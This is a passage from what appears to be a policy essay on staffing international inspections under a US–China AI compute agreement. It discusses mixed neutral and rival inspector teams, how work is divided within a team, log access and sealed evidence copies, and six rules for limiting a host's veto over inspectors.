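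If China rejected American inspectors but the United States accepted Chinese ones, mixed teams would work much better. Four neutrals and eight Chinese inspectors could cover the American sites, and the other 11 neutrals could fill all but one of the 12 posts in China. But Chinese officials would then be inspecting American companies while no Americans inspected Chinese ones, and Congress would be unlikely to accept that for long.

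The example is optimistic because it assumes that everyone is always available. If each post needed two people to allow for leave, travel and training, mixed teams would need 16 neutral inspectors when there are only 15, and direct inspection would need 24 Chinese inspectors when there are only 21. Vetoes would also do more damage if they removed the best specialists. In 2023, Iran's vetoes removed about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for the country.

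### Dividing the work inside a mixed team

Adding a neutral inspector to a team from a rival country does little to protect the host's secrets, because a single rival inspector can take a secret home. The secrets are safer only if the rival's inspectors see less than they would without the neutral inspector. The neutral inspector can also serve as a witness, which protects the host from an invented accusation and makes a true one more believable to other countries.

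Suppose a Swiss team leader and two American specialists visit a data centre in Shanghai to check compliance with a cap on training runs. The leader counts the chips, checks the seals on the monitoring devices and chooses some racks at random. A host engineer brings up the scheduling logs for those racks. The Americans read the logs in a closed room, answer a fixed list of questions about the size of each job, and leave their notes behind. If the leader's checks were enough on an ordinary visit, the Americans might not need to enter the server hall.

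The host's engineer would operate the computer. The IAEA's 1968 rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbid inspectors to operate a plant or to direct its staff to carry out a particular operation. An AI agreement could keep the ban on operating the machines, but it would have to let inspectors choose which logs the engineer opened, because otherwise the host could show them only the harmless ones.

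The team would also need someone who could read Chinese. In the Baghdad raids, inspectors needed Arabic speakers to decide which of thousands of pages to take. An inspector who depends on the host's translator can't tell what the translator has left out. This language requirement, which isn't included in the example above, would further shrink the pool of suitable neutrals.

A technique from Iraq could help settle later disputes about the evidence. In early 2003 a French-led team made two copies of the computer drives of Iraqi trading companies. The inspectors took one copy away and left the other with the Iraqis under an IAEA seal. They also calculated a digital fingerprint of each drive so the Iraqis could check for tampering. Harack and colleagues propose similar commitments for AI. An AI developer wouldn't let a copy of its logs leave the building, but the host and the inspectorate could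 each seal a copy on site.

The team must also be able to issue a report when its members disagree. In Korea, two pairs of countries had equal votes, and a tie between them could prevent the commission from reporting at all. A mixed AI inspection team would do better to let the leader send the report and any member attach a dissent. Washington would then learn whether its own specialists disagreed with the Swiss leader, even if it didn't learn all their reasons.

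This division of work suits a limit on computing much better than a ban on research. A neutral leader can stop an American specialist from photographing a rack, but may not be able to tell whether her question about an experiment serves the inspection or her country's companies. Under whole-lab inspection, the specialists would read so much of the company's work that the leader could do little to limit what they learned.

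### Limiting the veto

Every design that uses the rival's nationals depends on the host accepting some of them. An AI agreement could limit the host's veto in six ways, but each would have some drawback for a host that had found a real spy.

| Rule | Abuse it prevents | Cost to a host with a real security concern |
|---|---|---|
| The host must give reasons | Removing inspectors to punish their government or their findings | It may expose an informant or an intercepted message |
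| A cap on refusals | Rejecting candidates one after another until posts stay empty | It may have to admit a suspect after using up its refusals |
| A minimum accepted pool | Accepting too few people to cover the sites | It must accept someone even if every candidate looks suspicious |
| Silence counts as consent | Delaying inspections by not answering | A suspect gets in if the security check takes too long |
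| Automatic referral | Obstruction that officials are reluctant to challenge | Its refusals become a dispute between governments |
| Matching refusals by the other side | One side using its veto freely while the other holds back | Keeping out a real spy costs it one of its own inspectors abroad |

A cap and a duty to give reasons work better together than separately. In the example, a cap of one third would let China refuse eight of the 24 Americans without explanation, leaving 16 for 12 posts. To refuse a ninth, it would have to show its evidence in confidence to someone both governments had agreed on. China could protect its sources in most cases and would have to explain itself only when its refusals began to threaten the inspections. Like any limit on refusals, the cap should apply separately to each specialism.

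A minimum pool requires the host to keep accepting inspectors until it reaches an agreed number. Unlike a cap, it helps when the inspectorate has too few candidates to begin with or when accepted inspectors resign. The sending state could abuse this rule by nominating only intelligence officers, so it should have to offer more candidates than there are places. With 18 candidates for 12 places, the host could refuse six and still meet its minimum.

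Treating silence as consent puts pressure on the host's security service, especially at the start. In the example, China would have to check 24 Americans and 15 neutrals at once. A three-month deadline, like the one in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, would be fairer than 30 days. The neutrals could start counting chips under temporary designations while China was still checking the American specialists.

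Automatic referral needs a body that can act on it. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the Director General decides whether to take repeated refusals to the Board. An AI agreement could remove that discretion and require a referral whenever the pool of accepted inspectors fell below the minimum. But if the council had only two members and decided by consensus, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the refusing state could block any response. The referral should therefore have a consequence that needs no vote. For instance, the agreement could require the inspectorate to tell both governments after 30 days which sites it could no longer verify. The host would keep its evidence secret, and the relying state could decide how to respond.

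Matching refusals are the riskiest of the six. The threat of them probably protected inspectors under New START, and it does no harm as long as neither side carries it out. Once the refusals start, equal numbers leave the smaller group short of inspectors first. In the example, ten refusals by each side would leave 14 Americans but only 11 Chinese, one too few for the American sites. Two governments that both disliked being inspected could also match each other's refusals until no inspectors were left, each blaming the other.

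A refusal could instead bring extra checks at the host's own sites. If China rejected an American specialist, for example, it would have to accept a second neutral inspector and more frequent log checks at that site until a replacement arrived. Inspections in Texas would continue as before. A host that had found a real spy would probably accept the extra checks, but one that mainly wanted less scrutiny would gain little by refusing.
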